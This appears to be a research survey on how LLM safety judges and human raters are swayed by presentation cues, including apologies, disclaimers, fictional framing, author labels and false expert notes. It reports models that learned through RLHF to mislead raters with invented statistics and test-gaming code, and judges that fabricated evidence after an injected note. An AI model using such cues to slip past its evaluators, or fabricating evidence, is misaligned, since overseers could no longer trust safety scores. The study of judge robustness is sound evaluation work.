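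A larger judge model is not reliably less biased. In four of the five model families that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested, apologies shifted the smaller model's win rates more than the larger model's. In three of those families, however, the order of the replies influenced the larger model more.

Newer models may be more robust, though the evidence is indirect because the tasks differed. When comparing two replies, Claude 3 Haiku preferred the apologizing copy by 67 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which labeled one reply at a time, changed only 0.4% of its verdicts after a false refusal. GPT-4o-mini was vulnerable in both studies, which suggests that the change of task alone doesn't remove the problem.

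### Evidence on judges from late 2026

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled test of these cues on the strongest current models. Zhou and colleagues used small and mid-priced chat models to limit costs.

The closest substitute is *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), a November preprint that includes Claude Opus 5 as a judge. Two chatbots each answered 900 jailbreak prompts, and eight judges labeled the answers as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Bin Safi compared the other seven judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash but did not treat Gemini's labels as the truth. Claude Opus 5 agreed with 143 of the 152 compliance labels Gemini gave the first chatbot and 117 of the 128 it gave the second. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 8 of the 152 and none of the 128.

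The smaller judges did especially poorly on fiction. Gemini found 26 compliant answers among the first chatbot's replies to prompts with a fictional frame. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labeled none of them compliant, Llama 3.3 70B labeled two compliant, and the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b labeled all 26 compliant. The smaller judges mostly labeled compliant answers evasive, apparently because the harmful content came in a story or a historical account.

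This is encouraging for newer judges, but it doesn't isolate the effect of presentation. The judges never saw a plain version of the same answer, and their instructions mentioned fiction and disclaimers when defining evasion, which may have made the mistake more likely. Gemini was also probably too lenient. In a small sample weighted to represent all the replies, human annotators judged that 27% of the first chatbot's answers complied, while Gemini judged that 16.5% did.

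### What this does to safety rankings

Cues can change how chatbots rank on safety unless they lower every chatbot's measured harm by the same proportion. Chatbots differ in how often they apologize or add disclaimers, and judges may respond differently to the same cue in different chatbots' replies. The false refusal flipped GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on 39% of Vicuna's harmful replies and 26% of Llama-2's, but on 8% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If all four chatbots had used it, Vicuna would have seemed to improve the most, although none would have become safer.

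An apology could also change a ranking based on direct comparisons. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, an apology caused a 15-point shift, which would take a model from winning 45% of its comparisons to winning 60%.

Zhou and colleagues could not confirm that their additions reorder a ranking, because the ranking was already unstable. Each of the four chatbots came first with at least one of the eight judges. The language-model judges also gave the chatbots very similar harm rates, between 93% and 100%. The researchers drew 2,000 random samples of the replies to see how much the ranking depended on which replies were chosen. For six of the seven language-model judges, the chatbot ranked safest kept its place in only 39% to 85% of these samples. Showing that a cue changes the order would require chatbots that differ more to begin with.

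The choice of judge can matter more than any of these cues. In Bin Safi's study, the second chatbot's attack success rate was 0% when Llama 3.1 8B judged the replies and 19.9% when Claude Opus 5 did. Yet Llama 3.1 8B's labels matched Gemini's on 78% of the replies, because most were clear refusals. A developer who checked only overall agreement could adopt Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and conclude that the chatbot was immune to jailbreaks.

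*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges against human labels on replies from several chatbots under various attacks. The judges' accuracy was often close to chance. The study warns that a chatbot may look robust because its style of responding makes judges miss harm. However, the dataset included only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so it is a useful stress test but a poor basis for estimating the judges' accuracy on ordinary replies.

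Comparing every model with a reference model under the same judge removes some of the error. The industry consortium MLCommons takes this approach, but Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that it can't remove errors that depend on a reply's length or format. In a test against human labels, their combination of automated judges missed 16.4% of harmful replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones.

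Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe replies and most harmful ones would report at least 37.9% of all replies as harmful, whatever the true rate. The benchmark reports only 18.65% as harmful under attack. The judges must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe replies in the benchmark than in the human-labeled set, so the published error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's scores.

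### Changing what the judge grades

The easiest remedy is a better grading instruction. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini two instructions, both of which told it to disregard tone. The ordinary version also warned that a reply can begin by refusing and then supply harmful detail, but the false refusal still flipped 19.9% of correct verdicts. The shorter, content-only version told the judge to ignore disclaimers and framing too, and to decide only whether the reply contains specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. This cut the flip rate to 1.7% with the same model and replies.

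The experiment doesn't show which difference between the instructions mattered, or whether the content-only version works as well on other models. The content-only version may also have a small drawback. When a refusal ended with a lecture about danger, GPT-4o-mini wrongly changed 2.3% of its correct "safe" verdicts under the content-only instruction, compared with 0.4% under the ordinary one. The difference is only a few replies and may be due to chance.

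A user who rewrites a judge's instructions should test the judge again, because Weng and colleagues found that judges of AI agents reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewording of a safety policy as to real changes in what it allowed. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they largely kept applying their own safety standard, even when told to apply another. An instruction might therefore make a judge ignore apologies without making it apply the user's safety policy.

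Some policies treat attitude as part of the harm, so telling a judge to ignore it would be wrong. The MLCommons standard has separate scores for whether a reply treats dangerous behavior as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. For most kinds of harm, the maximum score on either one makes the reply a violation. A reply that explains how to commit a crime is a violation even if it condemns the crime. A reply that gives only general background can also be a violation if it treats a dangerous request as routine, and adding a sentence of condemnation could make it acceptable. Under this standard, a judge that changes its verdict after a disclaimer is therefore sometimes correct. The separate scores let a reviewer see whether the tone or the practical help decided the verdict.

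Breaking the decision into smaller questions can also improve accuracy. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six methods of grading jailbreaks, five of which used the same underlying model. The best, JADES, divides the harmful request into smaller questions and finds the sentences that answer each one before scoring them. It agreed with human labels on 95.2% of 330 difficult replies, compared with 85.5% for a method that gives a single overall verdict. JADES might well ignore an apology, because an apology answers none of the smaller questions, but Mu did not test this by varying how the replies were presented.

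### Choosing a different judge

gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and the HarmBench classifier look like good choices for judging replies with added sentences. But the classifier has trouble with stories, so users should also test a judge on the styles it will handle in practice. Such tests can be cheap, since Zhou and colleagues spent less than $10 on all their judgments. They recommend publishing the flip rate next to any safety score, much as scientists report measurement error.

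Developers can also train guard models to be more consistent. Pinneri and Louizos trained their six guard models to give all paraphrases of a reply a similar score. Averaged over three levels of confidence, the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase changed the label fell from 28–51% to 7–25%, depending on the model. Accuracy on a separate safety benchmark improved for five of the six models.

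When the researchers used the average score of the paraphrases as the training target, some models became consistent by rating nearly everything as safe. A more cautious target avoided this, but the training did not always carry over to new styles. After training, the larger Granite Guardian was more likely to change its label when replies it had confidently rated safe were rewritten in styles such as legalese and pirate talk. Greater consistency also did not guarantee accuracy. The larger ShieldGemma's rate of changed labels fell by almost half, but it still labeled only 49% of the benchmark correctly.

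### Using several judges or repeated verdicts

A voting panel of judges can help when its members have different weaknesses. If GPT-4o-mini, Qwen-Plus and Claude Haiku 4.5 had voted on the replies with the false refusal, a wrong majority would have required a mistake by Qwen-Plus or Claude. Those two changed 0.7% and 0.4% of their correct verdicts, so the panel would have changed about 1% at most, compared with 19.9% for GPT-4o-mini alone. But a user who knew this could use Claude alone and save the cost of the panel.

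Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three panels of AI judges. One combined the larger model from each family, and another combined the smaller ones. For the third, they selected Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two had opposite preferences about the order of replies. This third panel was the most robust and agreed with people about as often as the best individual judges did, but apologies and reply order still influenced it. Most of the available judges favored apologies, so voting could not cancel that preference as easily as it could balance opposite ones. The panel might also do less well on new replies or cues, because the researchers chose its members using results from the same data they tested it on.

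Asking one judge several times helps only with random mistakes. With the false refusal, taking the majority of three verdicts reduced GPT-4o-mini's flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%, and all three verdicts were wrong for 14.4% of the replies. If each verdict had an independent 20% chance of flipping, the majority would be wrong about 10% of the time and all three less than 1%. Llama Guard 4's mistakes were even more consistent. The course framing flipped 12.3% of its correct verdicts in a single run, and all three verdicts were wrong for 11.9% of the replies.

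## Expert labels, affiliations and other claims of authority

A label, filename or reviewer's note can indicate who wrote a text or who has approved it. Labels that only name an author have fairly small average effects on the newest models' judgments, but a false note giving an expert's verdict can reverse a large share of a judge's correct decisions. The experiments in this section concerned answer quality, task success and the merit of research papers, not safety.

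### Labels that name an author

In February 2026, Marioriyad and colleagues published label-swap results for six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Each judge compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, with one text in each pair labeled "human" and the other "language model". The judges tended to favor the text labeled "human". On stories, the net shift ranged from 7 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3. On factual questions, it was only 6 or 7 points for GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen3 and Llama 3. A 6-point shift in 100 pairs is statistically significant under the McNemar test only if exactly six verdicts changed, all toward the human label, so the smaller effects could be noise.

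The paper ranks the labels as expert, human, language model and unknown, from most to least favored, but only the preference for human over language model rests on results from all six judges. Two judges were tested with the "unknown" label, and only GPT-4o was tested with "expert", on factual questions. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels were "expert" and "unknown", and 44% of the time when they were reversed. That 18-point shift is probably real, and it is larger than the 7-point shift between "human" and "unknown". *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) supports the top of the ranking with a different task. It found that the same opinion moved models' answers more when it came from human experts than from friends or other models, whether right or wrong.

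The judges' written reasons mentioned the human and language-model labels at most 2% of the time.

The most recent models still react to labels, though less on average. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Each model scored each document 152 times under each of six filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude". Changing the filename typically moved the score by 0.1 to 0.2 points. But Sonnet's scores for a single document differed by as much as 0.85 points between two filenames, almost half the gap between its average scores for the best and worst documents.

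The direction of the effect also varied by document. Sonnet scored one document 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude rather than a rival model, but scored another 0.56 points lower. A user therefore can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed bonus for each name. Labels sometimes affected older models much more strongly. In one comparison in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude's texts had a preference score of 60% under their true label and 18% under a "Gemini" label.

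### A false verdict from an expert

A judge that can check the facts has less reason to rely on anyone's reputation. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether this ability protects four judges of AI agents' work from being swayed by reputation. The agents' tasks came from five datasets and involved searching the web, organizing files, changing databases, working in a computer terminal and fixing software. The judges could read everything the agent had done and could investigate the result by, for example, running code or querying the database. Automatic checks determined which tasks had succeeded.

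Each judge graded every task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with one sentence added to the instructions, in which they told the judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the agent's work and "determined with confidence" that it left some requirements unmet, or that it met them all. They always chose the version that contradicted the judge's first verdict.

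| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without note | Accuracy if only false notes appear | Accuracy if every verdict is contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

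Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate when every note was false. The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" matches Opus's average when each of the five datasets counts equally, while the 38% in the table counts each task equally. The model is almost certainly Opus 4.7, as the paper's methods, results and technical settings have it, although the introduction and one appendix call it Opus 4.6.

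The results vary greatly by dataset. Qwen3 changed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts (77%) on database tasks, while Sonnet changed only 3% on software fixes, which could be noise. Brown and colleagues suggest that judges are harder to mislead when tests can settle the question, as they can for software. But Sonnet had also produced the software fixes and the terminal work, so it may have been defending its own output.

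The table's last column includes the cases where the first verdict was wrong and the note led the judge to correct it. These corrections made up for Sonnet's losses, but Opus still lost 14 points.

### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful changes into three types. In *over-trust*, the judge investigates and reaches the right conclusion but gives the expert's verdict instead. Without the note, one judge confirmed that an agent had correctly added all 200 customer records to a database and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it found the same evidence but failed the work, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

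In *hallucination*, the judge invents evidence or a requirement to justify the change. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then decided that the agent must have worked in the wrong folder, although its own check had shown that the folder was correct.

In *under-investigation*, the judge stops looking once it finds something that fits the note. In one case, an agent was supposed to analyze the salaries of about 240,000 employees but invented a table of 12 people instead. Without a note, the judge discovered this and rated the work 25% complete. When given a note that the work met every requirement, the judge never queried the real table and rated the work 95% complete.

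Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful changes and 67% of Sonnet's, while the other two judges' failures were spread more evenly across the three types. These figures cover ratings of qualities such as completeness as well as task success. A panel of three language models classified the changes, which is a weakness in a study of unreliable judges, so three people also classified 97 of them without seeing the panel's labels. By majority vote, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The panel had found hallucination almost three times as often as they did, so if anything it probably underestimated over-trust.

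More investigation is a poor remedy for over-trust, because the judge already has the evidence it needs. The two Claude judges were more likely to change a correct verdict on tasks where they investigated longer, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23 between the number of steps and whether the verdict changed. The longer investigation may not have caused these changes, since difficult tasks may both need more steps and leave more room for doubt, and a judge whose evidence contradicts the expert may keep checking before it defers. For the other two judges the correlation was negative, so longer investigation may help a judge that would otherwise stop too early.

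### Which wording has the most effect

Brown and colleagues compared different wordings by having Sonnet 4.6 check failed work for a fixed list of errors. The note named every error on the list. They measured the percentage of previously unmarked errors that Sonnet now marked.

An assertion that the errors were present had an effect of 65%, compared with 22% for a note that flagged the same errors and asked the judge to verify them. Certainty also mattered. The effect fell from 62% with "definitely" to 41% with "likely" and 22% with "possibly". The source of the assertion made the following difference:

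| Source of the claim | Effect |
|---|---|
| Domain expert | 80% |
| Reviewer | 69% |
| No source named | 62% |
| Automated checker | 54% |
| Another LLM judge | 38% |

Most of the effect therefore comes from the claim itself. Adding "domain expert" increased the effect by 18 points, while a note that named a source but made no claim had about as little effect as a neutral sentence of the same length. This resembles the results for safety judges, where sentences that made a claim flipped more verdicts than sentences that only changed the tone. The experiment covered only one model. It also had no correct labels for the individual errors, so it measures how much the judge shifted, not how often it was wrong.

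Even when the note came from someone who admitted to only skimming the work and thought it might be incomplete, the four judges changed 8% of their correct verdicts.

Notes with false claims of failure usually overturned correct verdicts more often than notes with false claims of success. On database tasks, for example, false claims of failure overturned 61% of correct passing verdicts, while false claims of success overturned 34% of correct failing ones. The pattern held on four of the five datasets but reversed on software fixes, where the rates were 21% for claims of failure and 36% for claims of success. If a safety judge behaved the same way, false alarms would be the more common error, but an endorsement could still get a dangerous system passed.

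### The cost of telling a judge not to defer

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The most effective was a one-line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion from the evidence.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% |
| Longer guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
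| Checklist requiring evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Second check of every failing verdict | 16% | 29% |

The warning prevented most of the harm, but it also prevented more than half of the corrections. Some of those corrections were luck, because the judge deferred to a note that happened to be right. But in about a third of the corrections across all four judges, the note prompted a useful new check. In one case, a website blocked a judge from verifying a claim about a list of films. The judge assumed the claim was true when it had no note, but when it had the note, it found an archived copy and saw that the claim was false.

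The warning is still worthwhile if notes are often wrong. Suppose Sonnet would judge 75 of 100 tasks correctly and a note contradicts it every time. At the rates in the table, without the warning it would lose about 14 correct verdicts and gain about 8, leaving 69 correct. With the warning it would lose about 4 and gain 3, leaving 74. If notes appeared only when Sonnet was wrong, the warning would only do harm, because Sonnet would correct fewer of its mistakes. Whether to use the warning therefore depends on how reliable the earlier reviewers are. The warning may also work less well against kinds of notes it wasn't written for.

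### Affiliations in peer review

Peer review is a useful comparison for safety reviews because both involve long technical documents whose authors may be well known. Two studies first posted in September 2025 tested whether language models score a paper differently when only the author's details change.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, gave nine models 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference to review. They attributed each paper in turn to eight highly ranked institutions and eight lower-ranked ones. All nine models favored the highly ranked group overall, but usually gave both versions the same score. GPT-4o mini scored papers that the conference had accepted higher under the stronger institution in 15.3% of comparisons, higher under the weaker one in 6.2%, and the same in the rest. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap, 25.2% to 7.4%.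 Some of its reviews described a weaker affiliation as a possible sign of limited resources.

The researchers also estimated how many decisions would change if the conference accepted papers above a fixed score. QwQ 32B moved 21.4% of the rejected papers into the accepted group when it was shown a stronger institution, and 17.5% when it was shown a weaker one. Most of these changes therefore came from adding any author, and the institution's rank accounted for about five of the 126 papers.

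The models' internal probabilities suggest that preferences may be more common than the final scores show. When the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by how likely the model was to give each one, Ministral 8B favored the stronger institution in 68.6% of comparisons for accepted papers, compared with 4.3% using the final scores. But this method counts even a 0.01-point difference as favoring an institution, so it can show that a preference is widespread without showing that it is large. The weaker group also included universities in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, and the author names matched the country, so some of the effect could be a response to nationality.

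*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired Harvard with Bridgewater State, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, so that both universities in each pair were in the same state. GPT-4o mini acted as editor and reviewer for ten published papers, each shown with the same 40 author names at all four universities. Papers attributed to the less prestigious universities received quality scores 1.0% lower from the editor and 0.6% lower from the reviewer. The share of reviews recommending rejection rose by half a percentage point from an average of 6.7%, which is barely significant at the usual threshold. Showing any author name and university, rather than none, reduced rejections by 1.7 percentage points.

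These effects are small, but the papers were good enough that the model rarely rejected them. A university's name could change more decisions on borderline papers. The study's estimates are very precise, but they may not hold for other papers because its 402,500 responses concern only ten papers and one model from 2024.

Human reviewers also respond to authors' names. Howell and colleagues describe a randomized trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding the names reduced acceptance rates for authors from highly ranked institutions. Popov cites a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees rated a paper as more novel, more relevant and more clearly written when a Nobel laureate had signed it. A laureate's name might be evidence that the results are sound, but it can't make the same text clearer. Neither study had people and models assess the same papers, so they don't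 show whether people or models are more biased.

### When reputation should count

These experiments show that judges give weight to a source, but whether they give it too much depends on how reliable real sources are. Brown and colleagues made the expert contradict the judge every time, and the peer-review studies assigned universities without regard to quality. Outside experiments, experts are often right, and the judges had no way of knowing that a researcher had invented the label, so it may be unfair to fault them for trusting it.

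If a judge and an expert answer a yes-or-no question independently and disagree, the judge should defer only if the expert is right more often. Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time and the expert 90%. Only the expert will be right in 22.5% of cases and only the judge in 7.5%, so the expert will be right in three out of four disagreements. An expert who is right only 60% of the time would be wrong in two out of three.

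Those averages no longer apply once the judge has checked the point directly. A judge that has counted 200 correct records in a database is almost certainly right about them, so an expert's general reputation is a weak reason to change the verdict. A specific objection, such as a missing field, would be a good reason to look again. Over-trust is therefore usually a mistake even when the expert has an excellent record.

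Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, provide a way to measure whether deferring helps. They had models answer yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law using a supplied text, and then told them that another assistant disagreed. If a model is right 90 times out of 100 and abandons 5% of its correct answers, it loses 4.5 of them. To break even, it has to fix 4.5 of its 10 wrong answers, or 45%, which is nine times the rate at which it abandons correct ones. In general, changing answers raises accuracy only if

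rate of changing wrong answers ÷ rate of changing correct answers > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the share of first answers that are correct. The more accurate a judge is to begin with, the more selective it must be. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, Sonnet needed a ratio of 2.96 and achieved 3.07, so its accuracy hardly changed. Opus needed 3.22 and achieved only 1.68.

In Tang and Lin's main comparisons, eight of the nine models, all but Claude Opus 4.8, became less accurate when another assistant labeled a specialist disagreed with them. Much of the loss came from the disagreement rather than the label. GPT-4o mini, for example, changed 10.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when it was labeled a specialist. When the anonymous assistant and the specialist gave the same short argument, four newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus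 4.8, changed their answers only about 2 percentage points more often for the specialist. Gemini 2.0 Flash was even 2.4 points more accurate when a specialist disagreed than when an anonymous assistant did.

Reputation deserves most weight on points the judge can't check, such as whether a laboratory followed its stated procedure. The judge also needs good information about the source's record. Howell and colleagues asked a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, to write CVs for their invented authors. The model gave tenure more often to those at prestigious universities, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive ones. A model with wrong information about a university may give the university's name too much weight, even if the name is informative.

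A source is counted twice when it influences a verdict that someone later treats as independent of it. Suppose half of all systems are safe, an expert is right 90% of the time and a judge is right 75% of the time. If they work separately and both call a system safe, the odds that it is safe are 9 × 3, or 27 to 1. If the judge read the expert's verdict and copied it, the odds are only 9 to 1. A decision-maker who thinks the two verdicts are independent would expect to be wrong once in 28 cases, but would be wrong once in 10. An author's record is also counted twice when a journal editor gives credit for it after reading scores from referees who saw the author's name. The same can happen with a certificate if the later reviewer has already seen it.

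### Judging before seeing the source

A reviewer can keep the benefit of reputation without counting it twice by judging the substance first.

1. Someone other than the judge removes names, affiliations, logos, endorsements and earlier verdicts, including from filenames.
2. That person checks whether the judge can still identify the source.
3. The judge records a verdict, the reasons for it and a level of confidence.
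4. The judge then sees the source, along with what any earlier reviewer examined and whether that reviewer worked independently.
5. The judge records any change and the specific fact that justifies it.
6. Over many cases, someone compares both verdicts with what later proved true and applies the break-even rule.

Step 2 is necessary because removing names may not be enough. GPT-4o mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers that Howell and colleagues used, probably because earlier versions were in its training data. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer do so. Human reviewers also often recognize well-known authors. It may be possible to disguise individual test results or sample outputs from a safety report on a famous model, even if the full report can't be disguised.

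Language models are easier to blind in one respect, since a new session contains only the text that the user supplies. Hiding the source is likely to be more reliable than telling a model to ignore it, because even with the best warning in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, 5% of correct verdicts were still overturned. But removing a prior review can also remove useful leads. A reviewer can keep these by turning each objection into a question without a name or a verdict, such as "Does the table include all current employees?" Such questions should sway a model less, since requests to check something moved Sonnet much less than assertions did.

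A language model's first verdict should usually stand unless the model finds new evidence at step 5. Tang and Lin's experiment closely resembles steps 3 to 5, and nearly every model's second answers were less accurate than its first. A real expert would probably reduce accuracy less, because the source in the experiment always disagreed with the model. Still, if a model changes its verdict without a new fact, asking a person to review the case is better than accepting the new verdict.

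## How human raters respond to fluent and confident answers

People who rate AI answers miss many factual errors, and they seem to miss more when the answer is confident or long. Most of the evidence comes from judgments of accuracy or overall quality. Few experiments appear to vary how an answer is presented while people rate its safety.

### Fluency and halo effects

Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants judged the statements true more often when they were easy to read.

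The *halo effect* is the tendency to let one trait influence judgments of other traits. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed students an interview with a lecturer who acted warmly in one version and coldly in another. Students who saw the warm version found the lecturer's appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one found them irritating. A rater might similarly assume that a well-written answer is accurate.

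Making AI answers look less polished is unlikely to make raters more careful, judging by research on hard-to-read fonts. In one well-known experiment, participants solved more trick math problems when the font was hard to read, which suggested that the effort made them think more carefully. But Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect.

Ratings of different qualities can go together without a halo effect, because good answers are often good in several ways. In their 2023 study of crowdworkers, Hosking and colleagues used a better test, which included some answers that a model had written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant, but their facts were no more likely to be wrong, and the researchers told raters to judge the facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked these answers more often for factual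 errors and self-contradiction, but no more often for repetition or bad formatting, so they weren't just finding fault with everything. Some may have misunderstood what counted as a factual error, but a halo effect is a plausible explanation.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In a second experiment with the same kinds of task, Hosking and colleagues gave five language models hidden instructions to answer in a particular style, such as "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

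| Requested style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers reported less than a third as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but the researchers found about twice as many in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. The researchers' figures are rough because they checked only 300 answers for factual errors, about 60 per style, and were testing their own hypothesis.

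The answers differed in substance as well as style. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the experiment can't show how many errors a confident tone alone would hide. But raters reported fewer errors as the true number rose, and the difference in substance doesn't easily explain that unless the errors in assertive answers were also subtler.

Complex wording had little effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported, but it may have made repetition harder for them to notice. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of the complex answers, while the crowdworkers found it in only 3.2%. For simply worded answers, the figures were 1.7% and 0.3%.

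Assertive answers also received higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This is weaker evidence of bias than the error counts, because the raters who scored assertiveness rated how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and an answer's quality can make it persuasive.

### Long answers with planted errors

Researchers can avoid arguments about the true number of errors by planting the errors themselves. Wu and Aji (2023) did this in *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models*, which shares only its main title with the paper by Zhou and colleagues. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, varying length, factual errors and quality of English, and corrected the versions by hand where necessary. Judges chose the better of two versions or declared a tie. They included 377 crowdworkers, 20 people with at least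 a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and GPT-4 itself.

The results are Elo ratings, which come from chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. A version rated 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

| Version | Crowdworkers | Graduates | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
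| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

The crowdworkers rated long answers with major factual errors above short correct ones, by a margin that implies the long answers would win 58% of the time. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while major factual errors lowered a long answer's rating by 66. The errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga.

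Some crowdworkers may not have been reading closely. Their ratings are bunched together, as they would be if many votes were random, and they agreed with the graduates only slightly more often than chance. But random votes can't explain a preference for longer answers. Some preference for them is reasonable because they usually contain more information, but it is hard to justify when that information is wrong.

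The graduates preferred short correct answers to long ones with major errors, by a margin that implies a 69% win rate for the short answers. GPT-4 preferred the short correct answers even more strongly, but it rated long answers with minor errors above them. It also rated correct answers in poor English below fluent answers with major errors. That version of GPT-4 is far behind today's models, so its results are mainly of historical interest.

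### When a model trains on raters' mistakes

If raters grade a fixed set of answers, their bias causes a fixed number of mistakes. RLHF makes the problem worse because it trains the model to produce more of whatever raters approved, including errors they failed to notice. After training, a larger share of the model's errors may therefore go unnoticed. If the developer then asks similar raters whether the model has improved, they may miss the same errors and conclude that it has.

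Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this effect with two small, 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

| Share of wrong answers that raters approved | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase |
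|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in wrongful approvals as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% in both tasks. Raters approved 6 percentage points more of the reading answers and 14 points more of the programs, although the models' answers were barely more accurate than before.

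The reading model had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that raters tended to try. These changes go beyond presentation, because an invented statistic is a false claim and passing a simple test is a real but inadequate achievement. Like a confident tone, though, they influence a rater who doesn't have time to check.

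The raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not making less effort. Wen and colleagues also trained models using the true answers as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward had made the other models misleading.

The main dispute is whether the reward was realistic. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the reading passages so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

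Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the reading experiment with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, it stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human ratings, the programming experiment or the version of the reading experiment that produced the 24.1-point increase, though the reward model in that version had not seen the passages either.

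The original authors replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories also shorten texts in training. They say they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read them.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF leads people to approve more wrong answers. It doesn't undermine the finding that they did so after training in this experiment, because the human raters had the passages. The experiment is better evidence of what can happen when the reward depends only on plausibility. A developer could create that situation without any bugs by asking raters to judge things they can't check.

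### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies suggest that readers are also impressed by how much information an answer appears to contain. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators scored answers from four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. They tended to score dense answers with many references higher, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. One question asked about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education that did not exist. Gemini's answer correctly noted this but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field, which the researchers considered speculative and misleading. None of the evaluators objected. Because the evaluators were members of the research team, and nobody varied the number of references while keeping the rest of an answer the same, the study is more useful for forming hypotheses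 than for measuring the effect of references.

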